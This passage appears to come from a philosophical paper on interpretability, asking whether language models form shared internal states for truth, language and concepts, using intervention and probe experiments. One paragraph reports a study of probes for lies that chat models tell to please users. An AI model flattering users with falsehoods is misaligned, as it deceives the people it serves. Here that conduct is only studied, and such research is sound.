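The swap from Spanish to French comes closest to misrepresentation here. The passage was Spanish, but the altered state fitted a French one, and the model then named Victor Hugo. A critic will object that the researchers created the error, just as someone could make the sorting machine treat a button as a coin by holding the relay closed. A naturally occurring error would be better evidence, especially if the model later corrected it. Researchers could look for passages whose language a model mistakes and check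 whether the shared state fits the same wrong language as the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) report a related result, in which a model forms the right concept vector but still gives the wrong answer. This gives some reason to distinguish the state from the response, as (C) requires, but it does not show that the state itself can be wrong.

It is hard to say what would count as an error in a model's representation of truth. Suppose a model's training text contains a popular falsehood, and the truth direction is active when the model processes it. The model has misrepresented the sentence if the direction stands for truth, but not if it stands for what people commonly write. This is the disjunction problem again, and fitting probes on statements that are both true and commonly written cannot solve it. Researchers would need sentences that have only one of these properties.

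Cameron Yetman argued in 2025 that representations, and not only memorised look-up, drive part of what language models do. Evidence such as the swaps between countries makes this plausible, since a table of memorised sentences would have no single entry that one could change to alter a capital, a language and a continent together. Largo, writing in *Synthese* the same year, made a case for looking beyond representation. Both views have some appeal when applied to addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One can naturally say that a feature represents "ends in 5", and the account of how the routes combine would lose little if it described only what activates each feature and what that feature activates.

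### Did the models have to share?

Finding a shared state in a trained model shows that training can produce one, but it does not establish the necessity claim (N), even if every model researchers have examined has such a state.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions. On questions with an unspoken middle step, the heaviest suppression reduced its accuracy almost to zero. This shows that this model had come to depend on those directions, not that every system must. Cutting the relay also stops the relay machine, even though the case-by-case machine works without one.

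The same experiment hints that the middle step need not be inside the model. Suppression harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in its inner workspace. The steps would then work like the bartender's row of glasses, though the model must still read them.

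Training also affects how much a model's representations of different kinds of truth overlap. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to be chat assistants. They fitted classifiers to the models' internal states on four ordinary kinds of truth, then tested them on lies told to please a user. In Llama-3.3-70B's family, the classifiers scored 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after. For the 8-billion-weight model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The chat models could still answer questions, but their representations of ordinary truth and of lying to please a user overlapped less than before.

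None of these experiments shows how a model without shared states would respond to a realiser unlike anything in its training. In most of them, researchers restricted the kinds of statement used to train the reader, but not those used to train the model. Johnston and Fusi's test had the same limit. Llama's training had already included facts, sums and stories when researchers fitted a reader on one of them. To test (N) for learners, researchers would have to train some models in a way that discouraged shared states, keep an entire kind of realiser out of the training text, and see whether only the models with a shared state could handle it.
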